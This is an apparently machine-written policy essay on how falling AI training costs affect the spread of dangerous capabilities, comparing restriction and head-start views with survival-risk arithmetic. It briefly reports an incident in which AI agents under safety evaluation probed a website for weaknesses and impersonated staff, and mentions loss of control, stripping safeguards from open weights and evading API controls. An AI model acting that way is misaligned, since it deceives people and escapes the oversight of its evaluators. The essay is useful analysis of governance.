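# Falling AI development costs, the risk of dangerous systems, and nonproliferation

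## What falling costs, proliferation and nonproliferation mean

The cost of building the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) model rises every year because developers spend ever more on compute, the chips and computing operations they use to train models on large amounts of data. But once someone has built a model with a given level of ability, the cost of building an equally capable one starts to fall.

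Falling AI development costs matter for policy because some AI capabilities are dangerous, such as guiding a novice through making a pathogen or breaking into the computers that run a power grid. Proliferation means the spread of a dangerous capability to more actors, whether they build it, copy it, buy it or steal it. Nonproliferation is policy that tries to limit which actors hold it. Researchers disagree about whether falling costs will cause proliferation and weaken nonproliferation, though both effects seem bound to follow. Part of the disagreement is about words, since "cost", "dangerous" and "nonproliferation" each have several meanings.

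### Two kinds of cost

*Frontier cost* is the price of building the most capable model that exists at a given time. *Trends in AI* (2026), a set of running estimates by the research group Epoch AI, puts the growth in frontier training costs at 3.5-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 contributing experts, estimates that developing a leading system from scratch already cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

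*Fixed-capability cost* is the price of reaching a given level of capability, and it falls after somebody first reaches that level. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives a modest example. Training a program to label the photographs in a standard test set with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021.

An invented example shows how the two costs move apart. Suppose that the best model of year 0 costs $100 million, that frontier cost triples every year, and that the cost of repeating any level already reached falls by two-thirds every year. (None of these figures is an estimate.)

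| Year | Frontier cost | Cost of matching the year-0 model | Cost of matching the year-1 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million | not yet possible |
| 1 | $300 million | $33 million | $300 million |
| 2 | $900 million | $11 million | $100 million |
| 3 | $2.7 billion | $3.7 million | $33 million |

A company with $5 million to spend cannot match the best model in year 0, but in year 3 it can build that same model with the same budget. By then a frontier model costs about 700 times as much, so the company is further behind the leaders than it was in year 0. That gap is reassuring only if the year-0 model was not already dangerous.

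Pilz and colleagues describe the mechanism behind this puzzle with two functions. Hardware price performance, *f*ₕ, converts an investment of *i* dollars into computing operations. Algorithmic efficiency, *f*ₐ, converts those operations into performance, so *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)). Both functions improve with time, and the improvements multiply. If a dollar buys twice as many operations and better methods need half as many, the cost of a given performance falls to a quarter. Fixed-capability cost is the smallest *i* that yields a chosen *p* in a given year. Frontier cost is the *i* that the biggest spender chooses. It rises because the leaders choose to spend more, not because any particular model has become harder to build.

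Chips are only part of the cost of developing a model. Epoch AI's *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models* put the pay of research staff at 29–49% of the development cost of several leading models, and better chips do not lower salaries. Training a model is also a separate expense from running it. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports a 13-fold yearly fall in the cost of reaching a given test score, but this is the cost of running models that somebody else has already trained.

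Helen Toner writes in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that a government can follow the frontier by watching the few projects with the largest computing clusters. But she argues that stopping the spread of a fixed ability, such as the ability to help a novice attack the US power grid, requires watching a group of potential holders that grows as the price drops.

### Ways of getting a capable system

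The most direct way to get a capable model is to train one, and falling training costs increase the number of actors who can afford to. Heim and Pilz point out in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* that this happens even when the leading companies share nothing, because others can reproduce their results. But most people who use a capable model did not train it, and an actor with bad intentions does not have to train one either.

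Some developers publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model responds. Anyone can download such an open-weight model, run it, and alter it with a short round of extra training. Nobody can recall the weights, and users can remove the safeguards more easily than they can bypass those of a closed model. Because the original developer has already paid for nearly all of the development, cheaper training affects proliferation through open weights mainly by letting more developers afford to build models worth releasing. Users still need chips to run the model, but perhaps not many. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics chip trailed the frontier by a year or less.

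Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers routinely and lawfully distil their own models, but they can also distil a rival's without permission. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, explains that the usual defences against theft do not help because the distiller never touches the weights and only has to ask the teacher questions. Anthropic alleges that three Chinese developers distilled its Claude models without permission, using over 16 million exchanges. Distillation can be very cheap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a reported $10,000 for fine-tuning one DeepSeek model on the outputs of another, although that excludes the student's original training. Distilling at scale still takes a good deal of compute, as IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* notes, so cheaper compute directly helps distillers.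 But they still need a teacher, so distillation alone cannot push the frontier forward.

AI systems can also proliferate through theft. In written testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) listed intrusions into company networks and disloyal insiders among the ways Chinese firms might obtain American models, training data and trade secrets. The cost of training doesn't matter to a thief, except that rising costs at the frontier make frontier models more valuable to steal.

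Last, an actor can rent access through an app or a programming interface (API) that sends requests to a model on the developer's own machines. The customer pays the price of running the model. The developer keeps the weights, so it can monitor requests, refuse some of them and close the account, though clever or persistent users can partly evade these controls.

Proliferation can therefore happen without a fall in training costs, and such a fall does not always contribute much to it. A tenfold cut in the price of training a model adds few new holders if an equally capable open-weight model is already free to download. The same cut could matter a great deal if every model that capable is closed and well guarded.

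### What "dangerous" covers

*Misuse* is harm that a person intentionally causes with an AI system. An *accident* is unintended harm from a system that fails at its task, for instance by inventing facts or writing faulty code that someone then relies on. *Loss of control* is harm from a system that acts against the intentions of its developer or user and nobody can easily stop.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes both accidents and loss of control as malfunctions, but reserves "loss of control" for severe cases, in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. A system would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that allowed it to do so. On evidence published before December 2025, the report judged that existing systems were not yet capable enough. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) lists a later, milder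 incident from October 2026, in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, probed the group's website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff during an outside party's safety evaluation. They reached no private data. This looks more like an accident than a loss of control, though the difference is one of degree.

Falling costs bear on these outcomes in different ways. Misuse requires ill will, so what matters is whether the newcomers include people who have it. An accident requires only carelessness, and a newcomer with a small budget and no safety staff may supply plenty. Loss of control could well come first from the most capable model of its day, in the hands of a leading developer that no nonproliferation policy would exclude. Toner accordingly confines her case to misuse and says that she is much less hopeful about adapting to machines more capable than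 people. (The categories can also overlap, since a person might deliberately instruct a system to escape oversight.)

Building a dangerous system is also different from using one, which a person can do by renting a model someone else built. Someone who builds a model that could help design a pathogen has not yet harmed anyone, and would still need materials, specialised equipment and practical laboratory skills that manuals don't fully convey. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, want governments to intervene at those later steps, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. Tobias Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, expects that such inputs may stay scarce and governable after models no longer are. It is uncertain how much the need for these inputs hinders attackers today, and computer crime requires fewer of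 them because the attack is itself software. For loss of control, the distinction between building and using nearly disappears, because a developer who tests a new system is already running it.

### Nonproliferation, nuclear and otherwise

Nonproliferation began as an effort to stop more states from getting nuclear weapons, and much of it works by restricting supply. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, inspects nuclear sites and tracks nuclear material. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, makes exports of this material, and of the equipment for processing it, conditional on the agency's safeguards. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) discusses these alongside informal groups of exporting states, such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Controls also apply to knowledge. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1954,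 information about the design of nuclear weapons is "born secret", meaning it is classified by default from the moment somebody thinks of it.

Other measures reduce states' desire for nuclear weapons. The United States promises to defend Japan and South Korea, which gives both a reason not to acquire their own. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty helped establish a norm that respectable states do not seek nuclear weapons. Sanctions, like those the UN Security Council has imposed on North Korea since 2006, penalize states that seek them anyway.

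In Sytsma's framework, which connects supply and demand, an actor has a reason to acquire a capability when its value, *v*, exceeds the cost of acquiring it, *c*. Supply controls raise *c*, and measures against demand, such as a promise of protection, lower *v*. Technical progress keeps lowering *c*, which weakens any supply control that never changes but does not weaken a promise of protection in the same way.

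Every nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which a state must either make in specialised plants or get from someone who already has it. This gave inspectors and exporters something physical to count, guard and refuse to sell, though some states evaded these controls by secretly acquiring centrifuges.

Advanced chips are the closest thing AI has to uranium, and the comparison has shaped policy since the United States restricted chip exports in October 2022. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) apply the nuclear model most fully in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They want states to track high-end chips and stop smuggling, to protect the weights of the most advanced models, and to have companies build in safeguards that detect and block malicious use. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) would extend controls to algorithms and training data, with the "born secret"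 rule as a precedent. All of these measures restrict supply. Hendrycks and colleagues direct theirs at terrorist groups and small pariah states, and it is hard to see what security guarantee a state could offer a terrorist group. For great powers, they propose deterrence through the threat of sabotage.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports two weak points in the nuclear comparison: chips give off no radiation that would help inspectors find them, and the release of a model's weights has no real nuclear counterpart. Toner adds a third with a thought experiment in which the amount of uranium needed for a small bomb keeps shrinking until the traces in ordinary soil are enough. Inspectors who once watched a few enrichment plants would end up watching everyone with a large enough plot of land.

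### Where the views part

Advocates of restriction, including Hendrycks and colleagues, argue that falling costs increase the number of dangerous actors who can build AI, so states must keep chips, model weights and the most hazardous capabilities out of their reach. Others, including Pilz and colleagues and Toner, expect the leading developers to reach each dangerous capability first, and want society to use that head start to prepare its defences. A third camp cites earlier weapons programmes to argue that skill, organisation and motive determine who builds a dangerous technology far more than its price does. Defenders of wide access consider restriction brittle and harmful to liberty, and expect defences spread across society to provide more safety. Kapoor and Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute takes a similar position.

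They disagree about how fast the cost of a fixed capability is falling, and for whom. They also disagree about whether human skill and motive matter less when a system can act without a person directing it, how long controls can hold while costs fall, and what governments would have to do to everybody else to maintain those controls.

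## The view that cheaper building adds dangerous builders, so access must be restricted

The case for restricting access rests on the claim that if enough people can cause a catastrophe, at least one of them will want to. A technology that gives many people that power is therefore dangerous even if nearly all of them are harmless.

### Easy nukes

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom argues for this view with a counterfactual history. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Suppose that a bomb had needed only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery, rather than plutonium or enriched uranium. Szilard would have wanted to keep this secret, but he could hardly have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. A government could have closed the physics departments, but the expelled physicists would have wondered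 why until some of them worked it out. It could have seized batteries and glass, but people would have hidden some, and no civilisation can do without metal. Bostrom expects that extortionists, nihilists and people who wanted to see what would happen would have destroyed many cities. In his optimistic version, the survivors live with informants, police raids and executions for owning the wrong materials.

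Nine states have nuclear weapons, and no group outside government is known to have had one. Bostrom attributes this to luck. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Nobody can put a ball back or know beforehand whether the urn holds a black one, which stands for a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the *semi-anarchic default condition*. Devastation here means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. The default condition is roughly the present one. States cannot reliably stop a small group from doing something that more than 99% of people strongly oppose, and there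 is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital national interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so widely that a few people, the *apocalyptic residual*, would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Even a small share of people willing to use such a weapon could do enormous damage. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten million people could make a city-destroying bomb from glass and a battery, and that only one in 100,000 of them would use it. That would be a hundred people, enough to destroy a hundred cities.

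Bostrom calls this a Type-1 vulnerability, in which destruction becomes so easy that the residual can cause it. He distinguishes it from Type-2a, in which a few powerful actors gain a reason to use destructive power, as when a nuclear first strike becomes safe for the side that launches it. In Type-2b, many actors each do a little damage for ordinary reasons and the damage adds up, as in a much worse version of global warming. Type-0 is bad luck, in which a technology has a hidden flaw and even well-coordinated people would have gone ahead with it. Cheaper AI bears most directly on Type-1. Confining AI to a few states and companies does nothing to prevent Type-2a, because those are the actors who might be tempted to use destructive power. It prevents a Type-0 disaster only if none of them builds the flawed technology.

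No single price marks the point at which AI becomes dangerously cheap to build, because the danger depends on how much harm one success can do. Bostrom imagines "moderately easy nukes", where five semi-skilled people must work for a year to make one bulky bomb of a few kilotons. A rich terrorist group would become much more dangerous, but most cities would probably survive. In "moderately easy bio-doom", the same team works for the same year and produces a pathogen that can kill billions from a single release. Bostrom expects civilisation to last only a few years in this case, since one team has to succeed only once. Similarly, society might live with a cheap AI tool for breaking into poorly defended office computers, while a tool for designing pandemics could be intolerable at a thousand times the price.

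### Counting holders

In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2018), the physician John Sotos modelled the same intuition mathematically to estimate how long a technical civilisation can expect to last, partly to explain why astronomers have found no others. His model has two parameters. *E* is the number of people, groups or states that control a means of ending civilisation. *P* is the probability that each of them triggers it in a given year, whether from malice, madness or incompetence.

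One holder gets through one year without a disaster with probability 1 − *P*. If the holders act independently, *E* of them must pass that test *Ey* times in *y* years, so the chance that civilisation survives is

(1 − *P*)^(*Ey*).

Setting this to one half and solving for *y* gives the median survival time. For small *P*, ln(1 − *P*) is very nearly −*P*, so the median is about

ln 2 / (*E* × *P*), or 0.69 / (*E* × *P*).

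If 1,000 holders each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a disaster in a given year, their combined risk is about 1% a year, and the median time to a disaster is about 69 years. With 10,000 holders, each no more malicious or careless than before, the median falls to about 7 years. In this model, the chance that a disaster has occurred reaches 5% much sooner, after about five years with 1,000 holders and about six months with 10,000.

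Falling costs would add holders gradually, and Sotos also gives a formula for this case. If the number of holders, *E*, grows at a continuous rate *r*, a median of *M* years shrinks to ln(1 + *rM*)/*r*. Starting from the same 1,000 holders, growth of 10% a year cuts the median from 69 years to about 21, and 30% a year cuts it to about 10.

Sotos's model fits bio-doom much better than easy nukes, because it ends at the first trigger. To count as a holder in the model, someone must be able to make the weapon and deliver it on a sufficient scale. Designs for nuclear weapons are comparatively well known, yet Sotos sets *E* for them at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia. Someone with a very capable AI model but no laboratory would not be a holder either.

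Nobody knows *P*. To see how bad things could be, *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (Sotos, 2021) supposed that all of the roughly 180,000 people who had published five or more articles on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015 could make a civilisation-ending plague, and that each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of doing so. Civilisation's median survival time was then 3.8 years. If those numbers had been right from the end of 2015, civilisation would have had about one chance in seven of reaching the end of 2026. Its survival is modest evidence that *E* or *P* was far lower. The model can show how a tenfold rise in the number of people with this capability changes the risk, but not how high the risk is now.

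### From price to holders

Neither *E* nor *P* is a price, so the argument needs another step to apply to falling costs. In Sytsma's framework, a lower cost gives more actors a reason to acquire a capability, but how many more depends on how budgets are distributed.

Sotos counted the people and families who could pay various sums for the staff and equipment to make a civilisation-ending microbe. The medians in the last column are based on each of them having a one-in-a-million chance per year of doing it.

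| Price of the project | People and families who could pay | Median survival |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | about 24 | about 29,000 years |
| $10 billion | 228 | about 3,000 years |
| $1 billion | 2,755 | about 250 years |

Between the last two rows, the price falls tenfold and the number of potential holders rises twelvefold. Large fortunes roughly follow a power law, in which the number of people who can afford a price *c* is proportional to *c*^(−*a*). The figures here imply an *a* between 1.1 and 1.4, so the number of potential holders rises somewhat faster than the price falls over this range.

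The table leaves out states, companies and criminal organisations, and hardly anyone would spend an entire fortune on such a project. Organisations' budgets also cluster around certain sizes, so a steady decline in price could look harmless for years. A fall from $100 billion to $50 billion may add no potential builders, but a fall that brings the project within an ordinary university department's budget adds thousands at once.

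Advocates of restriction tend to overlook that the AI system may be a small part of the total cost of an attack. If training the model accounts for a tenth of that total, making it free cuts the total by a tenth and, on the figures above, adds about 12% to the number of holders. Cheap AI can multiply the holders tenfold only if it is the main expense or if it reduces the other expenses, for instance by replacing scientists whom an attacker would otherwise hire. Sotos expects it to reduce the other expenses. He describes designing a biological weapon as a search through an enormous number of possibilities, and expects software that narrows the search, even software with no general intelligence, to make the task feasible for many more people.

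### Do the holders behave as the model assumes?

Holders are not all independent. Ten members of one terrorist cell who would only act together count as one holder, and treating them as ten makes the median too short. Wars and panics also make many holders dangerous at the same time. For a given average risk, this clustering makes survival more likely than in the model, because a second catastrophe in the same week does not further reduce the chance of survival.

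Imitation, by contrast, would add attackers. Bostrom thinks that after one attack with an easily made nuclear weapon, everyone would have the idea. Sotos's model can't include imitation because it ends with the first catastrophe, but imitation matters a great deal for weapons that destroy one city at a time.

Uncertainty about *P* can lengthen the median if every holder has the same *P*. Sotos says that his results are a best case because any spread of *P* around its average shortens the median, but this is true only of differences between holders. Suppose that the shared *P* is equally likely to be 0.000019 or 0.000001. The average is still 0.00001, but with 1,000 holders the median rises from 69 years to about 116, because civilisation would probably last for centuries if the lower value were correct.

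Differences in how dangerous holders are prove easier to account for. Sotos shows that as long as no one's *P* exceeds about 0.1, a holder three times as dangerous as the rest can be counted as three holders. The risk depends on the sum of everyone's probabilities, which a single person can dominate. In his example of 2,755 billionaires with a one-in-a-million chance each, raising one person's chance to 15% cuts the median from 251 years to 4.2.

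This weakens any argument that only counts builders. Suppose a price cut adds 9,000 new holders to the original 1,000. If the newcomers are hospitals and drug companies, each a hundred times safer than the original holders, the median falls only from 69 years to about 64. If nine of the 9,000 are instead apocalyptic sects, each with a 1% chance per year of acting, the median falls to about 7 years. A tenfold increase in ordinary holders would give the same figure, but here the nine sects account for nearly all of the drop.

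The view therefore depends on who gains access as the price falls. Its advocates can fairly answer that the first holders of an expensive technology are mostly governments and large companies, which have property to lose and rivals watching them. A high price keeps out poor fanatics along with everyone else who is poor, and a lower one can let in sects as well as hospitals. Someone who acquires a weapon in order to use it has a *P* close to 1, so very few such people can add more risk than everyone else combined. Even without them, the risk can be high if enough people have access. Sotos imagines a million hospital staff who routinely engineer contagious viruses to treat cancer. To keep the risk of catastrophe to 1% over ten years, each would need a *P* of no more than one in a billion, which he suspects human nature does not allow.

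### Hanson's doubts

The economist Robin Hanson admires Bostrom's work but is unconvinced by this part of it. In a 2018 blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he notes that many people in the technology world believe small groups are becoming able to do ever more damage, through means such as guns, germs and computer hacking, but he has yet to see a data series that shows it. He cites the writer Kevin Kelly, who held in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than a person could 200 or 2,000 years earlier. He also cites Anders Sandberg, then Bostrom's colleague at Oxford, who plotted an index of weapon lethality and found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do. Lethality rose steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but the AK-47 and the nuclear bomb were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams.

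We would expect a flat record if the urn contained a black ball that nobody had yet drawn, because Bostrom's hypothesis concerns a threshold, and the years before a threshold need not show a trend. This reply is sound as far as it goes, but if no past record can count against the hypothesis, none can support it either. Anyone who says that AI in particular is about to create a Type-1 vulnerability therefore needs evidence about AI.

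If small actors have stayed weak because large weapons need many skilled people, as Sandberg's remark about support teams suggests, then a machine that supplies the skill removes what kept the trend flat. Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar argument using Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult whose sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000. They contend that a similar group with AI guidance could do far worse. As evidence, they report that by early 2025 some leading systems, without bioweapons safeguards, outscored experts on numerous virology benchmarks. These benchmarks test knowledge, which was only one of the things such groups lacked.

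Hanson also shares lawyers' worry that bad cases lead to bad law. It is very hard to weigh an unlikely catastrophe that more government would prevent against one that it would cause. Bostrom says almost nothing about the second kind because he considers the dangers of surveillance and world government already well known. Hanson answers that anyone looking for new advantages of governance should look equally hard for new drawbacks.

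This objection counts more against restricting access than against the claim that cheaper building adds dangerous builders. Bostrom thinks that a general ability to survive Type-1 technologies would require real-time surveillance of everyone, in some cases set up before the technology arrives. People can support narrower restrictions without accepting this. Bostrom lists partial measures for biology, such as background checks at some laboratories, licences for amateurs, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that nobody needs to own a synthesis machine. Most proposals for restricting AI are much closer to this last measure than to universal surveillance.

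### Proliferation as the default

Bostrom's argument is about technology in general. Choussat applied it to the price of AI in a series of 2025 essays. In *AI and Cheap Weapons*, Choussat plays down the danger that developers will choose to release hazardous models, and instead expects better algorithms to keep making such models cheaper to train until nearly everyone can get the associated weapons. On this account, proliferation is the default outcome if governments do little.

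The central example is an AI system that can give expert advice in any science, including the biology a terrorist would need. Choussat expects that a leading company will be able to afford one by the early 2030s. In an illustrative story set in 2035, a startup raises $110 million and trains one, and by the end of that decade the cost has fallen to single-digit millions.

Choussat derives these figures from an estimate that training such a system would take 10³⁵ computing operations and an assumption that the effective compute a dollar buys roughly triples every year. The underlying model, by Epoch AI, starts at 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar in 2023. Calculating the cost of 10³⁵ operations from these values does not give Choussat's prices.

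Epoch AI, however, treats its estimate as a soft upper bound, since someone may find a more efficient way to automate expert reasoning than imitating experts' writing on a vast scale. It therefore reduces the number of orders of magnitude between the requirement and 10²⁵ operations, about the largest training run of 2023, to five-sevenths of the original figure. For a requirement of 10³⁵, the gap falls from ten orders of magnitude to about seven, which lowers the requirement to roughly 10³². The table shows the cost with each requirement, if the threefold yearly gain never slows.

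| Year | Cost if 10³⁵ operations are needed | Cost if about 10³² are needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $250 quadrillion | $350 trillion |
| 2031 | $38 trillion | $53 billion |
| 2035 | $470 billion | $650 million |
| 2039 | $5.8 billion | $8 million |

The right-hand column comes close to Choussat's story, although the startup would have to wait another year or two. The projection therefore rests on the lower requirement, and 10³⁵ is misleading as a description of it. It also rests on the threefold gain continuing. Choussat expects gains to taper around 2040 and mentions ceilings of about 250-fold for hardware and 10,000-fold for algorithms. If those are the only gains available, the total is 2.5 million-fold, and the price in the right-hand column stops falling at about $140 million. (In Epoch AI's own model the 250-fold ceiling covers only the extra gains from specialised chips, on top of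 ordinary improvement, so the price can fall further.)

The compute requirement is uncertain. Epoch AI derived it by estimating how much compute a model would need to produce scientific writing that a human judge could not tell from an expert's. One important input, how much slower human judges are than an ideal one, came from an internal poll, and Epoch AI describes its parameter values as illustrative and highly speculative. The rate of algorithmic progress was estimated from image-recognition programs. The prices cover only compute, not salaries, data or failed experiments.

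None of this means the projection is too alarming. An attacker needs only good advice on one project, not a machine that can write an indistinguishable paper in every science. If the virology scores that Hendrycks and colleagues cite measure what they seem to measure, models trained with a tiny fraction of 10³² operations already have a good part of the relevant knowledge. The projected dates could be wrong by a decade either way, but the price is almost certainly falling.

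Choussat's more original point is that cheaper training makes theft easier, because more companies hold a dangerous model and a thief can choose the company with the worst security. A finished model is a file that fits on a portable drive. Many employees need access to it, its developers must decrypt it to run it, and business rivals and intelligence services have reason to want it. In 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within a week someone had posted them for anyone to download.

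The arithmetic is the same as in Sotos's model. Suppose each company has a 2% chance per year of having its model weights stolen. With five companies, the chance of at least one theft in a year is about 10%. With 50, it is about 64%, and the newer companies would probably have weaker security than the first five. Epoch AI projects that the number of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations will reach tens to hundreds by 2030. The number of models is only a rough guide to the number of targets, because one company may train many of them and guard them together.

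Someone who buys or downloads a stolen model pays only to run it, so a training cost of $100 million is a barrier only until the model is first stolen. Running costs are also falling. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of running a model that reaches a given benchmark score falls about five- to tenfold a year.

Still, the extra targets matter mainly for a limited period. While only two or three well-guarded companies can train a dangerous model, there are few places to steal one from. Once thieves can afford to train their own or can download a released equivalent, they gain little by stealing one. The danger from theft peaks in between, when a startup can afford the training but a terrorist group cannot. Choussat's story is set in that period.

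### Restricting chips, weights and use

Hendrycks and colleagues draw the policy conclusion. They would not restrict every AI system. If a technology helps defenders more than attackers, they want it to spread widely, and if it favours attackers but can do only local damage, they regard restriction as debatable. They reserve firm limits for technology that favours attackers and can cause a catastrophe. In their judgement AI that assists with pandemics or with attacks on power and water systems belongs there, because cures take longer to make than pathogens do to spread, and because utilities often run software that nobody has patched for years. (Toner, in her reply, would rather spend the period before these abilities spread on improving the defences.)

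Their plan for tracking chips, which they call compute security, would require sellers to get a licence that names the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Buyers with a good record could be exempt if they reported every resale. Inspectors would visit data centres, with help from tamper-evident cameras, to check that the chips were still there, and would verify the destruction of chips that owners declared obsolete. A chip can also find its position to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by timing signals from several known places. This is precise enough to tell whether it has left the country, and its firmware could shut it down if it has. Chips could also require new cryptographic permission at intervals, or connect only to chips on an approved list.

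The argument for restricting chips is that compute predicts capability. Hendrycks and colleagues report a correlation of more than 95% between the compute that went into a model and its benchmark performance. This is good evidence that an actor without many chips cannot match the leaders, but weaker evidence that such an actor cannot reach a fixed, dangerous level of capability, because the compute needed for that keeps falling. How long chip controls can last is therefore a serious question for the policy, though even temporary controls would delay some people.

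Information security is meant to stop Choussat's thieves. Companies would give access to the weights only to staff who need it and would watch for disloyal insiders, while governments would help vet employees and share what they know about hackers' methods. Hendrycks and colleagues aim only to protect against well-resourced terrorists and ideologically motivated employees, and consider it implausible to keep out a superpower. Trying to do so could take years and would drive away foreign researchers, including the Chinese nationals who make up more than a tenth of the research staff at most American AI companies. The limited aim makes sense if what matters is the sum of everybody's *P*, because a rival government that steals a model is only one more holder and has a great deal to lose, whereas weights on a public website reach the whole apocalyptic residual.

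Under what Hendrycks and colleagues call AI security, the public could use a capable model for some purposes but not others. Developers would train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter inputs and outputs, and add mechanisms that interrupt a model when its internal processing turns to weapons. Each safeguard will miss some misuse, and the hope is that another will catch it. Identity checks would let a virologist at a known laboratory ask questions that an anonymous new account could not. Of all the proposals, these checks best address the differences in risk between users, because they sort people by how dangerous they are likely to be, which a price cannot do. Governments would test the safeguards, and developers would be presumed partly liable if someone used their models to cause a catastrophe. Hendrycks and colleagues prefer liability to licensing for developers because good practice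 changes every year and most agencies could not keep up.

Identity checks and filters work only while the developer controls the model. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore also propose an international agreement, modelled on the Biological Weapons Convention, against publishing the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist. Governments already cooperate out of self-interest to keep pathogens from terrorists, and they would have the same reason to join this agreement.

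## The view that the leaders' head start gives time to prepare

Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists permanently. Pilz and colleagues, like Toner, doubt that anyone can do this and would rather prepare while only the biggest spenders have those capabilities.

### Why the biggest spenders arrive first

In the model of Pilz and colleagues, a dollar buys more compute over time, and a given amount of compute yields better performance. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power that a dollar bought in AI chips doubled about every two years. Between 2012 and 2022, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given accuracy in image recognition every nine months. Together these trends cut the price of a given accuracy about 3.6-fold a year, close to the fall of about 3.8-fold a year in their photo-labelling example.

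On a graph of performance against spending, the curve rises because more money buys a better model. When efficiency improves, the curve shifts up and to the left. A developer can then reach the same performance for less money, which is the *access effect*, or get more performance from the same budget, which is the *performance effect*. Because both effects come from the same shift, a discovery that helps a small laboratory catch up with last year's best model usually also helps the leader build a better one.

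Pilz and colleagues took this idea from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020), which worked it out for data instead of money. Let *f*(*d*) be the performance a developer gets from a quantity of data *d*, and suppose that more data always helps. A more efficient method turns *f*(*d*) into *f*(*g*(*d*)), where *g*(*d*) is greater than *d*, so the developer gets results as if it had more data. Since more data helps, *f*(*g*(*d*)) is greater than *f*(*d*), which is the performance effect. If *g* is continuous, some smaller quantity *d*′ also satisfies *g*(*d*′) ≥ *d*, so it performs at least as well as *d* did before, which is the access effect.

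### Three developers and Capability X

Pilz and colleagues model three kinds of developer. A large compute investor spends heavily to advance the frontier. A secondary actor, such as a company adding AI to its products, has a substantial budget but does not aim to advance the frontier. An individual or small group of researchers has a very small budget. They initially assume that each developer spends the same amount every year, that all benefit equally from better chips and algorithms, and that each can use only the models it trains itself.

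"Capability X" is anything a model can do once its performance passes some threshold. Performance is a direct measurement, such as the error rate on a test set, and tends to improve smoothly, while a capability is something useful or harmful in the world, such as solving programming problems, and can appear abruptly. At first no one can train a model with Capability X. As efficiency improves, the large investor crosses the threshold first, followed later by the secondary actor and eventually by the individual.

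Pilz and colleagues draw their curves only to illustrate the idea, but a simple version of the model gives dates. Suppose efficiency multiplies by *g* every year and Capability X would cost *K* dollars at today's efficiency. A developer with a budget of *i* dollars reaches it after *t* years, when *g*^*t* × *i* = *K*, so

*t* = ln(*K*/*i*) / ln *g*.

The table uses the 3.6-fold yearly gain from image recognition and invented figures for everything else, with *K* at $360 million.

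| Developer | Budget | Reaches Capability X |
|---|---|---|
| Large investor | $100 million | year 1 |
| Secondary actor | $1 million | between years 4 and 5 |
| Individual | $1,000 | year 10 |

Subtracting one date from the other gives the head start, ln(*i*₁/*i*₂) / ln *g*, where *i*₁ and *i*₂ are the two budgets. *K* cancels out, so how hard the capability is to reach doesn't affect how long the leader has it alone. Only the ratio of the budgets and the speed of progress matter. A leader who spends ten times as much gains only 1.8 years. Faster progress shortens the warning time. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, the secondary actor would arrive two years after the leader instead of 3.6.

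The largest developers should therefore usually be the first to reach a dangerous capability, such as breaking into computers, designing pathogens or evading human control. Governments that want early warning have only a few companies to watch, and Pilz and colleagues want those companies to test their models thoroughly and share what they find. The leader also stays ahead. When the individual in the table reaches Capability X in year 10, the large investor still has 100,000 times as much money to spend on training, and it might use its better models to protect everyone else.

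Two of the starting assumptions, constant spending and full sharing of improvements, understate the head start. Leading developers increase their spending. If the large investor raised its budget 3.5-fold a year, the growth rate Epoch AI estimates for the frontier, it would reach Capability X after about six months, and nobody else would get there sooner. Leading developers also keep some improvements to themselves. OpenAI published details of the architecture and data behind GPT-2 in 2019, but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023.

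### How the head start can shrink or go to waste

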